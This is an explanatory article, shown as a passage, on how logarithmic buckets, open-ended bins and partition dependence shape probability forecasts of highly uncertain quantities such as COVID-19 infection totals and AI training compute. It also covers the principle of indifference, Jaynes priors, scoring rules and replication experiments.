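# How logarithmic buckets shape forecasts of highly uncertain quantities

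## Logarithmic buckets and how a forecast is read from them

Forecasters often have to estimate a quantity whose size they know only very roughly, such as the eventual number of infections in an epidemic or the computing power that a future AI system will need. One common method is to divide the possible values into intervals, called buckets (or bins), and ask for the probability that the true value falls in each. When the possible values run from thousands to billions, question writers usually choose logarithmic buckets, whose edges grow by a constant factor (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on). The number, width and end points of the buckets can change both the answers people give and the figures analysts compute from them.

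On 27 January 2020 Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, opened the question *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), about the total before 2021. The World Health Organization had reported 2,798 confirmed cases by that day, according to the background to a question on a similar site, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). The world's population was a little under 8 billion, more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the case count, and in January 2020 nobody could rule out much of that range.

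Buckets of equal width work badly for such a question. Ten buckets from zero to 8 billion would each cover 800 million people, so an outbreak of 5,000 infections would fall in the same bucket as one that infected twice the population of the United States. If the buckets were narrow enough to separate small outbreaks, say 10,000 wide, there would be 800,000 of them. The problem comes from using a linear scale, where equal distances represent equal differences. On a logarithmic scale they represent equal ratios, so the step from 5,000 to 50,000 is as long as the step from 50 million to 500 million. Metaculus used a logarithmic axis from 50,000 to 1 billion, with marks at 595,000, 7.07 million and 84.1 million, each about twelve times the one before.

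A complete forecast of an uncertain quantity is a probability distribution, which divides 100 percent probability among all the values the quantity might take. In the probability format, one of the two main ways to report a distribution, the question writer fixes the buckets and the forecaster gives a probability for each. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the common approach to continuous quantities in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment Open used it for the outbreak, with five buckets running from "less than 10,000" to "more than 200,000" reported cases by 20 March 2020. The outcome fell in the last bucket, which is an open bucket because it has no outer edge. The weakness of open buckets is that they don't separate the values inside them, so a forecaster who expected 250,000 cases and one who expected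 25 million could have given identical answers.

In the quantile format, the question writer fixes the probabilities and the forecaster supplies the values. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. For example, 5 percent of the probability lies below the 5th percentile, and half lies below the 50th percentile, or median. The yearly influenza forecasting contest of the US Centers for Disease Control collected bucket probabilities in its early seasons and has collected quantiles since 2021–22 (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks*, 2023).

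### One belief on two scales

Suppose a forecaster's belief about some count is bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, centred on 10,000, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. She thinks there is a 68 percent chance that the true number lies between 1,000 and 100,000. In the quantile format, she would give about 230, 10,000 and 440,000 as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. In the probability format, with tenfold buckets, she would fill in the second column below. The other two columns are calculated from the same belief.

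| Bucket | Probability | Average probability per unit of width | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 2% | 0.023% | almost nothing |
| 100 to 1,000 | 14% | 0.015% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 34% | 0.0038% | 1% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 34% | 0.00038% | 9% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 14% | 0.000015% | 28% |
| Above 1 million | 2% | no width to divide by | 62% |

The probabilities are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale but not on the linear one. The median is 10,000 on both, because stretching or squeezing an axis does not move probability from one side of a value to the other.

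The mean does depend on the scale. It is the probability-weighted average of all possible values, so a few very large values can dominate it. For a belief that is bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, the mean on the natural scale equals the median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Here s is one order of magnitude, or about 2.303, so the multiplier is about 14.2 and the mean is roughly 142,000. The forecaster gives the true number only about a one-in-eight chance of exceeding that mean. The open top bucket, to which she gave 2 percent of her probability, contributes 62 percent of the mean, as the last column shows.

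The mode, the value where probability is densest, moves the other way. Density means probability per unit of the scale, so the mode depends on the scale. Per order of magnitude, her forecast peaks at 10,000. Per single unit of the count, the density in the third column keeps rising towards the top of the table, where the values are smallest, because a bucket such as 10,000 to 100,000 spreads its 34 percent over 90,000 whole numbers while the lowest bucket spreads its 2 percent over only a hundred. The mode on this scale is the median multiplied by e^(−s²), or about 50, even though she thinks it 99 percent likely that the true number is larger. The "most likely value" of this forecast is therefore 10,000 or 50, depending on the scale, and the "expected value" in the statistician's sense is 142,000.

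These gaps grow very fast with uncertainty. With the median still at 10,000, the mean would be about 19,400 if the standard deviation were half an order of magnitude, and about 400 million if it were two orders of magnitude.

### From buckets to a mean and a spread

An analyst who receives only the six percentages has to estimate the rest of the distribution. The standard methods come from economics, where central banks have for decades asked professional forecasters for bucket probabilities on inflation and growth. Those surveys use buckets on the natural scale, mostly of equal width, so the methods need some adapting for logarithmic buckets. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) describe the usual methods in *Surveys of Professionals*. The simplest places all of a bucket's probability at its midpoint. The mean is then the probability-weighted average of the midpoints, the variance is the probability-weighted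 average of their squared distances from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Some analysts instead spread the probability evenly across each bucket, which leaves the mean unchanged and slightly increases the variance.

Where the probability sits inside a bucket matters a good deal when the bucket spans a factor of ten, though it hardly matters for half-point inflation buckets. The arithmetic midpoint of 10,000 to 100,000 is 55,000, which is the mean if the probability is spread evenly along the natural scale. The geometric midpoint, halfway along the logarithmic scale, is about 31,600. The arithmetic midpoint is 74 percent larger than the geometric one in every tenfold bucket, but only about 15 percent larger in buckets spanning a factor of three and 6 percent larger in those spanning a factor of two. If the probability is instead spread evenly along the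 logarithmic scale (a log-uniform distribution), the mean of the 10,000 to 100,000 bucket is about 39,100, somewhat above the geometric midpoint.

Open buckets have no midpoint until the analyst closes them. Clements and colleagues describe the typical practice, which they call ad hoc, of giving an open bucket the same width as the closed ones or twice that width. On a logarithmic scale even "the same width" is ambiguous. The bucket from 100,000 to 1 million is 900,000 wide, so a top bucket of the same natural width would end at 1.9 million, and one of the same logarithmic width would end at 10 million. Doubling the logarithmic width takes it to 100 million. Here is what each choice does to the mean of the worked example, whose true value is 142,000:

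| Top bucket closed at | Mean from arithmetic midpoints | Mean from geometric midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 128,000 | 86,000 |
| 10 million | 221,000 | 127,000 |
| 100 million | 1,244,000 | 282,000 |

The same six percentages yield means that differ by a factor of fourteen. The standard deviation on the natural scale also varies widely. With arithmetic midpoints, it is about 0.8 million if the top bucket ends at 10 million and 7.5 million if it ends at 100 million. The true value is about 2 million.

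The analyst can avoid most of the problem by working on the logarithmic scale throughout, averaging the exponents (2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and so on) rather than the values. The centre is then exactly 10,000, and the spread is 1.03 orders of magnitude with single-width end buckets or 1.09 with double-width ones. These figures summarise the belief well, but they do not help someone who needs the natural-scale mean, such as an expected number of deaths or an expected cost.

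The analyst can also fit a curve by picking a family of distributions and adjusting its parameters to minimise the squared distance between its cumulative probabilities at the bucket edges and the reported ones. Clements and colleagues note that most studies use a normal or a generalised beta distribution, and that the method needs probability in at least three buckets; for respondents who use only one or two, analysts usually fit a triangular distribution instead. A curve that is normal on the logarithmic scale would recover the worked example perfectly, but only because the example was built from one. Another curve could match all six percentages but have a heavier tail above a million and no finite mean.

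Quartiles are safer because, as Clements and colleagues point out, open buckets don't affect the interquartile range (the 25th to the 75th percentile) unless one of them holds more than a quarter of the probability. The quartiles usually fall inside a bucket, though, so a reader still has to guess where. In the example, the true lower quartile is 2,100, while interpolating gives about 3,400 on the natural scale and about 1,850 on the logarithmic scale.

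Real forecasts sometimes put more than 25 percent of their probability in an open bucket, which leaves at least one quartile without a value. Forecasters on Metaculus shape a smooth curve rather than fill in buckets, but question writers can leave the ends of the range open, a feature the site announced in *Numerical question updates*. The site's *Scores FAQ* explains that it collects only a total probability beyond an open end, so each open end works as an open bucket. Its first question on the outbreak, *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020), opened on 19 January with a top edge of 100,000. The crowd's final forecast put 78.9 percent above that edge, so all three quartiles were given only as ">100k". The version of 27 January raised the top edge to 1 billion and produced a usable median of 331 million and a lower quartile of 64 million. The upper quartile still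 had no value, because 28.8 percent of the probability lay above 1 billion. The answer was also above 1 billion when Metaculus resolved the question in 2022. In March 2020 the site opened a third version, again titled *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), that covered only the range from 1 to 8 billion.

Professional economists have also put much of their probability in open-ended buckets. In early 2009 the European Central Bank's forecasters were so pessimistic about growth that probability piled up in the lowest, open-ended bucket, and Clements and colleagues judge that uncertainty is especially hard to calculate for that round. In *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, Vansteenberghe (2026) found the same problem in the top bucket of the bank's inflation forecasts of 2022–23. He closed that bucket at 10.62 percent, the highest euro-area inflation in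 his sample, and warned that the resulting level of uncertainty in those rounds is "an order of magnitude rather than a measurement". He also found that a break in the measured uncertainty of the equivalent US survey came from halving the bucket widths in 2014, though a reader might attribute it to the Federal Reserve's announcement of an inflation objective in 2012.

### Where such buckets appear, and what can shift the answers

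Logarithmic scales are common where the stakes or the unknowns span many orders of magnitude. Each step on the likelihood scale in the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* was a tenfold increase, and the Cabinet Office explains in its *Risk assessment methodology* that non-linear scales allow very different risks to be shown on one chart. Forecasts of AI training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, rely heavily on logarithmic scales. One Metaculus question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* (2023), asks about the largest training run before gross world product grows that fast, on a scale from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP with both ends open. On Manifold, a site where users bet on outcomes, *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model* offered roughly threefold buckets. The creator of another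 Manifold market, *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, changed its buckets to roughly even factors of three after a trader said he was betting on the "uneven log scale".

That trader had noticed that the layout of the buckets might be affecting the odds. Psychologists distinguish three such effects. Partition dependence means that stated probabilities tend to change when the same possibilities are divided into different categories. For example, a forecaster who gives 34 percent to "10,000 to 100,000" may give more than that in total once the bucket is split in two. A range effect means that answers shift or spread out with the position and width of the scale, so an axis ending at 1 billion might produce higher medians than one ending at 10 million. Anchoring means that a number shown beforehand, such as the 2,798 confirmed cases in Good Judgment Open's background note, pulls a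 later estimate toward it.

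## The mathematics of why no set of buckets is neutral

A neutral layout, meant to keep the choice of buckets from affecting the answers, would be one in which someone who knew nothing about the quantity would give every bucket the same probability. This idea relies on an old rule that the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to prefer one to another. Norton's *Problems for Probability* quotes Keynes's definition and his warning that the rule "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions". The contradictions are especially large for quantities that span many orders of magnitude.

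### Indifference on different scales

Suppose someone knows only that a number lies between 1 and a million. Offered six tenfold buckets, she gives each of them one-sixth, which puts the chance that the number is below 1,000 at 50 percent. If she gives every unit of the natural scale the same probability instead, the chance is 0.1 percent. Both answers follow the principle of indifference, and other scales produce others:

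| Probability spread evenly over | Chance of a number below 1,000 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 0.1% | 500,000 |
| Its square root | 3.1% | 250,000 |
| Its logarithm | 50% | 1,000 |
| Its reciprocal | 99.9% | 2 |

Many quantities can be reported either directly or as a reciprocal. A health agency can report cases per person or people per case. Norton's example is the colour of light, which physicists describe by wavelength or by frequency. The bands from 400 to 500 and from 600 to 700 nanometres cover equal ranges of wavelength, but their frequency ranges are about 150 and 70 terahertz wide. Someone who is indifferent over wavelengths therefore can't also be indifferent over frequencies.

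The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) adapts a similar puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the chance that a cube's sides are shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But these are exactly the cubes with faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. They are also the cubes with volumes below an eighth of a cubic foot, so treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8.

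The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made puzzles of this type famous. In the best-known one, he asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. He got 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how he chose the chord. Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers was wrong and that the question was badly posed.

One possible solution is to apply the principle only to the finest division of the possibilities. This works for two tossed coins, where "one head" covers two outcomes (head then tail, and tail then head), but a continuous quantity has no finest division. A count can be divided into whole numbers, but giving each whole number the same probability gives the same 0.1 percent as the natural scale.

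Norton objects that even when a finest division exists, ignorance alone does not make its parts equally likely. The four results of tossing two coins are equally likely because of how people toss coins. If the coins are in a collector's display case, the collector probably arranged them to show one head and one tail. Similarly, epidemics grow by multiplication, so nothing in the way they spread seems to make every possible total equally likely. This knowledge of how epidemics grow, rather than ignorance, is a decent reason to ask about them on a logarithmic scale.

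### The case for and against the log-uniform distribution

The best-known attempt to single out one scale, by the physicist Edwin Jaynes in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), favours the logarithmic one. Harold Jeffreys had earlier proposed that someone ignorant of a positive quantity x should use a probability density proportional to 1/x. The area under 1/x between any two points depends only on their ratio, so every tenfold bucket gets the same probability, as in the log-uniform distribution. Jeffreys's reason was that the rule has the same form for x as for any power of x. A forecaster would therefore get the same probabilities using length, area or volume. If the factory's cubes have sides between 0.1 and 1 foot, the log-uniform distribution gives a 70 percent chance of a side below half a foot.

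Jaynes gave a deeper argument from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He imagined two observers estimating the rate of some random event with watches that run at different speeds. If one observer's figure for the rate is x, the other's is qx, where q is the ratio between the watches. They are describing the same events, so their probability densities for the rate, f and g, must satisfy f(x) = q·g(qx). Neither knows anything about the time scale, so they have the same information, and f and g must be the same function. Therefore f(x) = q·f(qx) for every q, which is true only if f(x) is a constant divided by x.

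The argument is valid, but it demands complete ignorance of the scale. As Jaynes put it, if a change of scale makes the problem look different to someone, that person was not completely ignorant of the scale. A forecaster in January 2020 knew the number of confirmed infections and the size of the world's population, and infections are counted in a natural unit, one person, so multiplying everything by a thousand would have made her problem look very different. Jaynes's method also gives different results for different kinds of quantity. For an unknown probability p, he derived a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is uniform over the logarithm of the odds. This density is close to log-uniform for very small risks but very different for risks near 50 percent.

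The more practical objection concerns the ends of the range. The total area under 1/x from zero to infinity is infinite, so the rule is not a probability distribution until someone cuts it off. As the Wolfram Data Repository's *A Catalog of Jeffreys Priors* notes, people who apply it choose a finite range. If the range runs from a to b, the chance of a value below c is log(c/a) / log(b/a), and both ends stay in the formula:

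| Range | Chance of a number below 1,000 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 million | 50% | 1,000 | 72,000 |
| 1 to 1 billion | 33% | 32,000 | 48 million |
| 1 to 1 trillion | 25% | 1 million | 36 billion |

The lower limit matters just as much. If the smallest possible cube has a side of 0.01 feet instead of 0.1, the chance of a side below half a foot rises from 70 to 85 percent. With a lower limit of zero, as in the original puzzle, the log-uniform distribution gives no answer.

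Jaynes would reply that a known limit is information and should affect the result. That seems right for a limit such as the world's population. Often, though, nobody knows the limits, and the person who draws the axis chooses them. On the Metaculus axis from 50,000 to 1 billion infections, a log-uniform forecast would have had a median of 7.07 million. Extending the axis to 8 billion would have raised the median to 20 million without any new information about the virus. Log-uniform estimates of the computing power that advanced AI would need have the same problem.

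Philosophers still disagree about whether any principle of this kind can work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Jaynes's approach as progress on the problems where it yields a unique answer. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that Jaynes's solution fails even for Bertrand's chords and that the paradox still refutes the principle. The dispute may not matter much for bucket design, because the question writer would still have to choose the end points even if Jaynes were entirely right.

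Forecasters can avoid dependence on the buckets by giving a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The statistician Peter Walley proposed that a person in complete ignorance should give every event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, however the other possibilities are divided. In *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999) asked students for lower and upper chances of drawing a red marble from a bag of unknown colours, and about 60 percent gave exactly 0 and 1. Evidence then narrows the interval. After N draws of which n were red, Walley's bounds are n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s), where s is a measure of caution that the forecaster picks. With two reds in eight draws and s = 2, the chance of red on the next draw lies between 20 and 40 percent, however many colours the question names. The drawback is that before any evidence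 arrives, the forecast for every bucket is an uninformative 0 to 100 percent.

### A pull towards equal probabilities

Forecasters usually know something, and few of them would defend the principle of indifference if asked. It can still affect their answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a typical forecaster starts from the ignorance prior (equal probability for each of the n listed buckets) and adjusts too little towards what she believes. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, turned a similar idea into a model in which the stated probability is a weighted average of the two. In simplified notation:

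stated probability = w/n + (1 − w)q

Here q is the probability the forecaster really believes and w is the weight on the ignorance prior. At w = 0 she reports her belief exactly, and at w = 1 she gives every bucket the same probability.

A forecaster with w = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, believes there is a 60 percent chance of "100 to 1,000", 30 percent of "1,000 to 10,000" and 10 percent of "10,000 to 100 million". With three buckets, her own probabilities are scaled to 70 percent of their size and the ignorance prior adds 10 points to each, so she reports 52, 31 and 17 percent. If the question writer splits the top bucket into four tenfold ones, the ignorance prior adds only 5 points to each of the six buckets, but 20 points in total to the range above 10,000. She then reports 47 and 26 percent for the two lower buckets and 27 percent for the range above 10,000, though she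 still believes that range has only a 10 percent chance.

The effect on the mean depends on where her 10 percent lies. Suppose she believes the lowest of the four new buckets has a 7 percent chance and the others have 2, 0.8 and 0.2 percent, so she reports 9.9, 6.4, 5.6 and 5.1 percent. The means below place each tenfold bucket's probability at its geometric midpoint, and the medians interpolate on the logarithmic scale. For the three-bucket report, the calculation divides the top bucket's 17 percent in the same proportions as her belief. The last row adds a seventh bucket, from 100 million to 1 billion, which she considers impossible.

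| | Stated chance above 10,000 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief | 10% | 680 | 98,000 |
| Reported in three buckets | 17% | 910 | 166,000 |
| Reported in six buckets | 27% | 1,300 | 1.8 million |
| Reported in seven buckets | 28% | 1,400 | 15 million |

The mean behaves this way because the mean of a weighted average of distributions is the weighted average of their means. With six buckets, the ignorance prior alone has a mean of about 5.9 million, so even at a weight of 30 percent it contributes far more to the forecast's mean than her own beliefs do. Each further tenfold bucket at the top multiplies the prior's mean by eight or nine. In this model, a question writer could therefore push the forecast's mean as high as he liked by adding buckets for values that nobody thinks possible.

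However many buckets the question writer adds at the top, the stated median can't rise past the 71st percentile of the forecaster's belief, which is about 2,400 in this example. Only 30 percent of the stated probability comes from the ignorance prior. Even if all of that landed above the median, the 50 percent below the median would have to come from the other 70 percent, and 50/70 is about 71 percent.

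This protection does not extend to the tails, which often matter most to people worried about extreme outcomes. The 95th percentile of her belief is about 52,000, but in the six-bucket report it is about 11 million. With a weight of 0.3 on the ignorance prior, buckets she considers almost impossible can hold more than 5 percent of the stated probability, and the 95th percentile then depends mostly on the bucket layout.

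Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, which in this model means a smaller w. A w of 0.05 would still put the six-bucket mean at about 390,000, four times the mean of her belief. So a small pull can matter a lot on a logarithmic scale, if the model holds there. Applying it to tenfold buckets is an extrapolation, because it was not built specifically for them.

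### Support theory

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers another explanation of why splitting a category raises its total. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, calls it the leading theory of partition dependence. In support theory, each description of an event has some support, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of a category is its support divided by the total support of all the categories listed. The theory assumes that the support for a combined category is no greater than the sum of the supports for its parts. Unpacking "death from natural causes" into heart disease, cancer and other causes may raise the total by reminding people of causes they had overlooked.

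Suppose the three original buckets have supports of 60, 30 and 10, and the four parts of the top bucket, listed separately, have supports of 6, 5, 4 and 3. The total support is then 108, and the probability of the top range rises from 10 percent to 18/108, or about 17 percent. The weighted-average model also predicts a rise, but because of the number of buckets. In support theory the rise depends on the content of the descriptions, and splitting the bucket would have changed nothing if the parts' supports had added up to exactly 10.

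The two accounts also differ on the buckets that were not split. In support theory, the lower buckets keep their 60:30 ratio after the split because their supports have not changed. In the weighted-average model, the ratio rises from 52:31 (about 1.7) to 47:26 (about 1.8).

For numerical ranges, the weighted-average account seems more natural. Reading "One million to 10 million" is unlikely to remind anyone of a cause they had forgotten, though it might make a very large outcome easier to imagine. Fox and Clemen concluded that greater availability of the listed events could not fully explain their results. The accounts are partly compatible, however, and some later versions of support theory include a pull towards the ignorance prior.

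Suleymanov's own model is a special case of support theory. He assumes that people want to report something close to their belief but also want to stay noncommittal, which he measures by entropy (a number that is highest when all the probabilities are equal). The probability they state is then proportional to their belief raised to a power λ, so they report their belief when λ = 1 and equal probabilities when λ = 0. This formula raises the probabilities of buckets that a forecaster considers very unlikely by less than the weighted average does, and it gives zero probability to a bucket she considers impossible. With λ = 0.69, the forecaster in the worked example would report 20 percent above 10,000 instead of 27 percent, and a mean of about 406,000 instead of 1.8 million, so the choice between two plausible formulas changes the size of the distortion more than fourfold.

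He fitted the model to an existing experiment in which 308 students at Berkeley estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. This makes a clean test because the true probabilities are known. The value 0.69 was the best single fit across all the layouts, but the layouts wanted very different values:

| Layout | Best-fitting λ |
|---|---|
| Eleven buckets, one for each number of heads | 0.82 |
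| Five buckets: 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 2.17 |
| Three buckets: 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 0.05 |
| One number of heads against all the others | 0.70 |

The students assigned close to a third to each of three buckets, but with five buckets they reported probabilities further from equal than the true ones. Neither support theory nor a weighted average with constant w easily explains this. In the fitted model, students judged five heads to be about 1.2 times as likely as four heads with eleven buckets and about 1.5 times as likely with five. Support theory requires the same ratio in both layouts, and the weighted average predicts a slightly smaller ratio with five buckets.

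So an analyst probably can't measure w or λ once and then use that value to undo the distortion in every layout. The coin experiment used an ordinary scale from 0 to 10, and it doesn't show how much the pull would vary across tenfold buckets.

### How scores depend on the buckets

Forecasting contests and platforms score forecasts once the answer is known, and a good scoring rule should at least discourage people from reporting anything but their beliefs. Three rules are common:

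- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the bucket that contained the answer. Higher is better.
- The Brier score gives each bucket a target of 1 if it contained the answer and 0 if it did not, and adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the targets. Lower is better.
- The ranked probability score does the same with cumulative probabilities. At each edge between buckets, it compares the stated chance of a value below that edge with 1 or 0. Lower is better.

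All three are "proper", meaning that for any fixed set of buckets a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Scores from different layouts still aren't comparable, and the layout can even affect who wins. Suppose forecaster A truthfully reports the beliefs from the worked example. Forecaster B gives 50 percent to "100 to 1,000", 30 percent to "1,000 to 10,000" and 5 percent to each of the four tenfold buckets above that. The answer turns out to be 50,000.

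| | A, three buckets | B, three buckets | A, six buckets | B, six buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −2.30 | −1.61 | −2.66 | −3.00 |
| Brier score | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Ranked score | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.93 |

On the logarithmic score, B wins with three buckets and A wins with six. This score depends only on the probability given to the bucket that held the answer. B gave more probability to the whole range above 10,000, which is a single bucket in the three-bucket layout, but A gave more to the tenfold bucket that held the answer in the six-bucket layout. B wins under the other two rules in both layouts, mainly because A put more probability on the lowest bucket.

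The logarithmic and Brier scores both ignore how far misplaced probability is from the answer. For example, suppose the answer falls in the third of four tenfold buckets. One forecaster gives the buckets 10, 50, 30 and 10 percent, and another gives them 50, 10, 30 and 10. Both get the same logarithmic score and the same Brier score, although the second put half her probability two orders of magnitude too low. Their ranked probability scores are 0.38 and 0.62, where lower is better, so only this rule favors the first forecaster. The placement of edges also matters more under this rule, because extra edges between a forecast and the answer add extra penalties. A question writer who divides one part of the range finely therefore increases the penalty for mistakes there.

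Scoring can also counteract the pull towards equal probabilities, though how strongly depends on the layout. If the forecaster with w = 0.3 is right about her beliefs, her distorted report lowers her expected logarithmic score by 0.023 with three buckets and 0.120 with six. The expected loss in ranked score rises from 0.011 to 0.078, but the loss in Brier score rises only from 0.011 to 0.026, because the Brier score squares each bucket's error separately and most of the errors in the tail are small. If she is overconfident, the distortion may help her. If the answer fell in the seventh bucket, which she thought impossible, an honest report of zero would give her a logarithmic score of minus infinity, while the 4 percent added by the ignorance prior would give her about −3.2.

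Very narrow buckets remove only some of these problems. The logarithmic score then depends on the forecaster's density at the answer, and switching from the natural to the logarithmic scale adds the same amount to everyone's score, so the ranking of forecasters stays the same. Under the ranked score, switching scales can change the ranking. If a forecaster names a single value with certainty, the continuous version of the ranked score is the distance between that value and the answer. On the natural scale, forecasting 1,000 when the answer is 10,000 gives a penalty of 9,000, and forecasting 1 million when the answer is 10 million gives a penalty of 9 million. On the logarithmic scale, the penalty for each is one order of magnitude. A contest that averages natural-scale scores over many such questions will therefore mostly reward accuracy on the few with the largest answers.

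## Experiments that split or merge the categories

Since the 1970s psychologists have tested for partition dependence by giving people the same question with the possibilities divided in different ways. Most of the experiments used named events, such as causes of death or rival business schools. A few used ranges of numbers, but none of those described here used buckets that grow tenfold, so applying the results to logarithmic buckets requires some extrapolation.

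### Fault trees and causes of death

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, with "all other problems" at the end. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), left branches out of such trees. People should have moved the probability of the missing causes to the catch-all branch, but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. When the researchers presented one branch as two, people judged it more important. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects.

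An open top bucket such as "more than 10,000" is much like the catch-all branch "all other problems", because it covers every larger order of magnitude. If forecasters treat it as people treated that branch, they will give it less probability than they would give the same values split into several buckets.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked undergraduates what percentage of deaths are from natural causes, and the average answer was 56 percent. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages were 18, 20 and 29 percent, which add up to 67. The increase was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. Forecasts of one-off quantities may therefore be especially prone to it, because they are hard to express as frequencies.

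The total may be higher because the separate questions remind people of causes they had overlooked, as support theory suggests. But each of the three questions also has an implied alternative (the person died of something else), so a tendency to answer closer to 50 percent would raise all three answers and therefore their total.

### The same Sunday, as one of two or one of seven

Fox and Rottenstreich produced the effect by changing only the wording of a question. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), they asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both wordings describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, with an ignorance prior of 1/2, while the second suggests seven, with an ignorance prior of 1/7. On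 this and two similar questions, 49 percent of the people who saw the many-way wording answered with the matching ignorance prior, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the two-way wording.

To check whether the many-way wording lowered answers in general, Fox and Rottenstreich asked whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Dividing the probability equally among seven days gives this event 5/7, compared with 1/2 for a two-way split. The many-way wording raised the average answer from 61 to 72 percent.

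These were small studies of students, with 42 people in the weekday study and 144 in the largest. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgement Under Uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans recruited online. Theirs was a registered report, in which reviewers approve the methods before the researchers collect any data. Each participant answered every question in one of the two styles of wording:

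| Question | Equal share, two-way / many-way | Mean answer, two-way / many-way | Implied weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 50% / 14% | 32% / 27% | 15% |
| Will Michigan win the lacrosse scoring title? | 50% / 14% | 28% / 25% | 8% |
| Will IBM's share price rise most of 30 stocks? | 50% / 3% | 20% / 18% | 4% |
| Will the warmest day be a weekday? | 50% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 47% |
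| Will an applicant get one of 10 jobs for 100 people? | 50% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 31% |

The last column is the gap between the mean answers divided by the gap between the equal shares. This equals w in the weighted-average model if everyone pictured the possibilities as the wording suggested.

The results for the Sunday and weekday questions replicated on every test. The job result replicated on the tests that compared answers, with medians of 70 and 50 percent. Both medians are high for a company that hires one applicant in ten, even though participants had read a fairly warm letter of recommendation. The lacrosse result was weaker, with a difference on a rank-based test but not on a comparison of means. Neither test showed a difference for the IBM question overall. The rank-based test did show one among participants who happened to get that question first, but Ding and Feldman concluded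 that question order probably had very little effect.

The fourth study replaced the stated probability with a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular company's share price rose more than any other in the Dow Jones index. In 2003 the company was General Motors, and 23 percent took the gamble with the two-way wording and 11 percent with the many-way wording. In the replication, which used IBM because General Motors had left the index, the figures were 21 and 24 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction. Espinosa's *Understanding Probability Assessments with Partitioned Framing* (2025) includes a reviewer's suggestion that people may behave differently when they choose than when they state a probability. A simpler possible explanation is that most people thought IBM's chance was too low for the wording to change their choice. The gamble beats $10 on average only if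 that chance is above 20 percent, and the median answers to the numerical IBM question were 10 and 5 percent.

Ding and Feldman called the replication "mostly successful" because three of the four studies replicated. They decided only after seeing the data that two out of three questions would be enough for the study with the Sunday, lacrosse and IBM items to count as a success. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". Both descriptions seem fair. Of the eleven effect sizes that Ding and Feldman compared with the originals, one was consistent, seven were smaller and three showed no effect. One of the seven, the difference in mean lacrosse answers, has a confidence interval that includes zero, so this count slightly overstates the replication's success.

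The replication suggests that the pull is real but varies widely, with an implied weight of 4 to 47 percent depending on the question. It also seems weaker for questions about share prices, and Ding and Feldman advise caution about applying the theory to financial judgments. However, these participants never saw a list of categories, and some clearly didn't picture the possibilities as the wording suggested. On the lacrosse question, which mentioned seven teams, 41 percent of the people given the two-way wording answered within five percentage points of 1/7. Forecasters who have to fill in visible buckets can't ignore the division as easily.

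### Business schools, numerical ranges and experts

The experiments in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* more closely resemble a forecasting form. In one, Fox and Clemen asked MBA students which business school would come first in the next *Business Week* ranking. Some students divided their probability among six categories: Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, Wharton and none of the above. Others had only two categories, "Wharton" and "Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, or another school other than Wharton". The median probability for Wharton was 30 percent with six categories and 60 percent with two.

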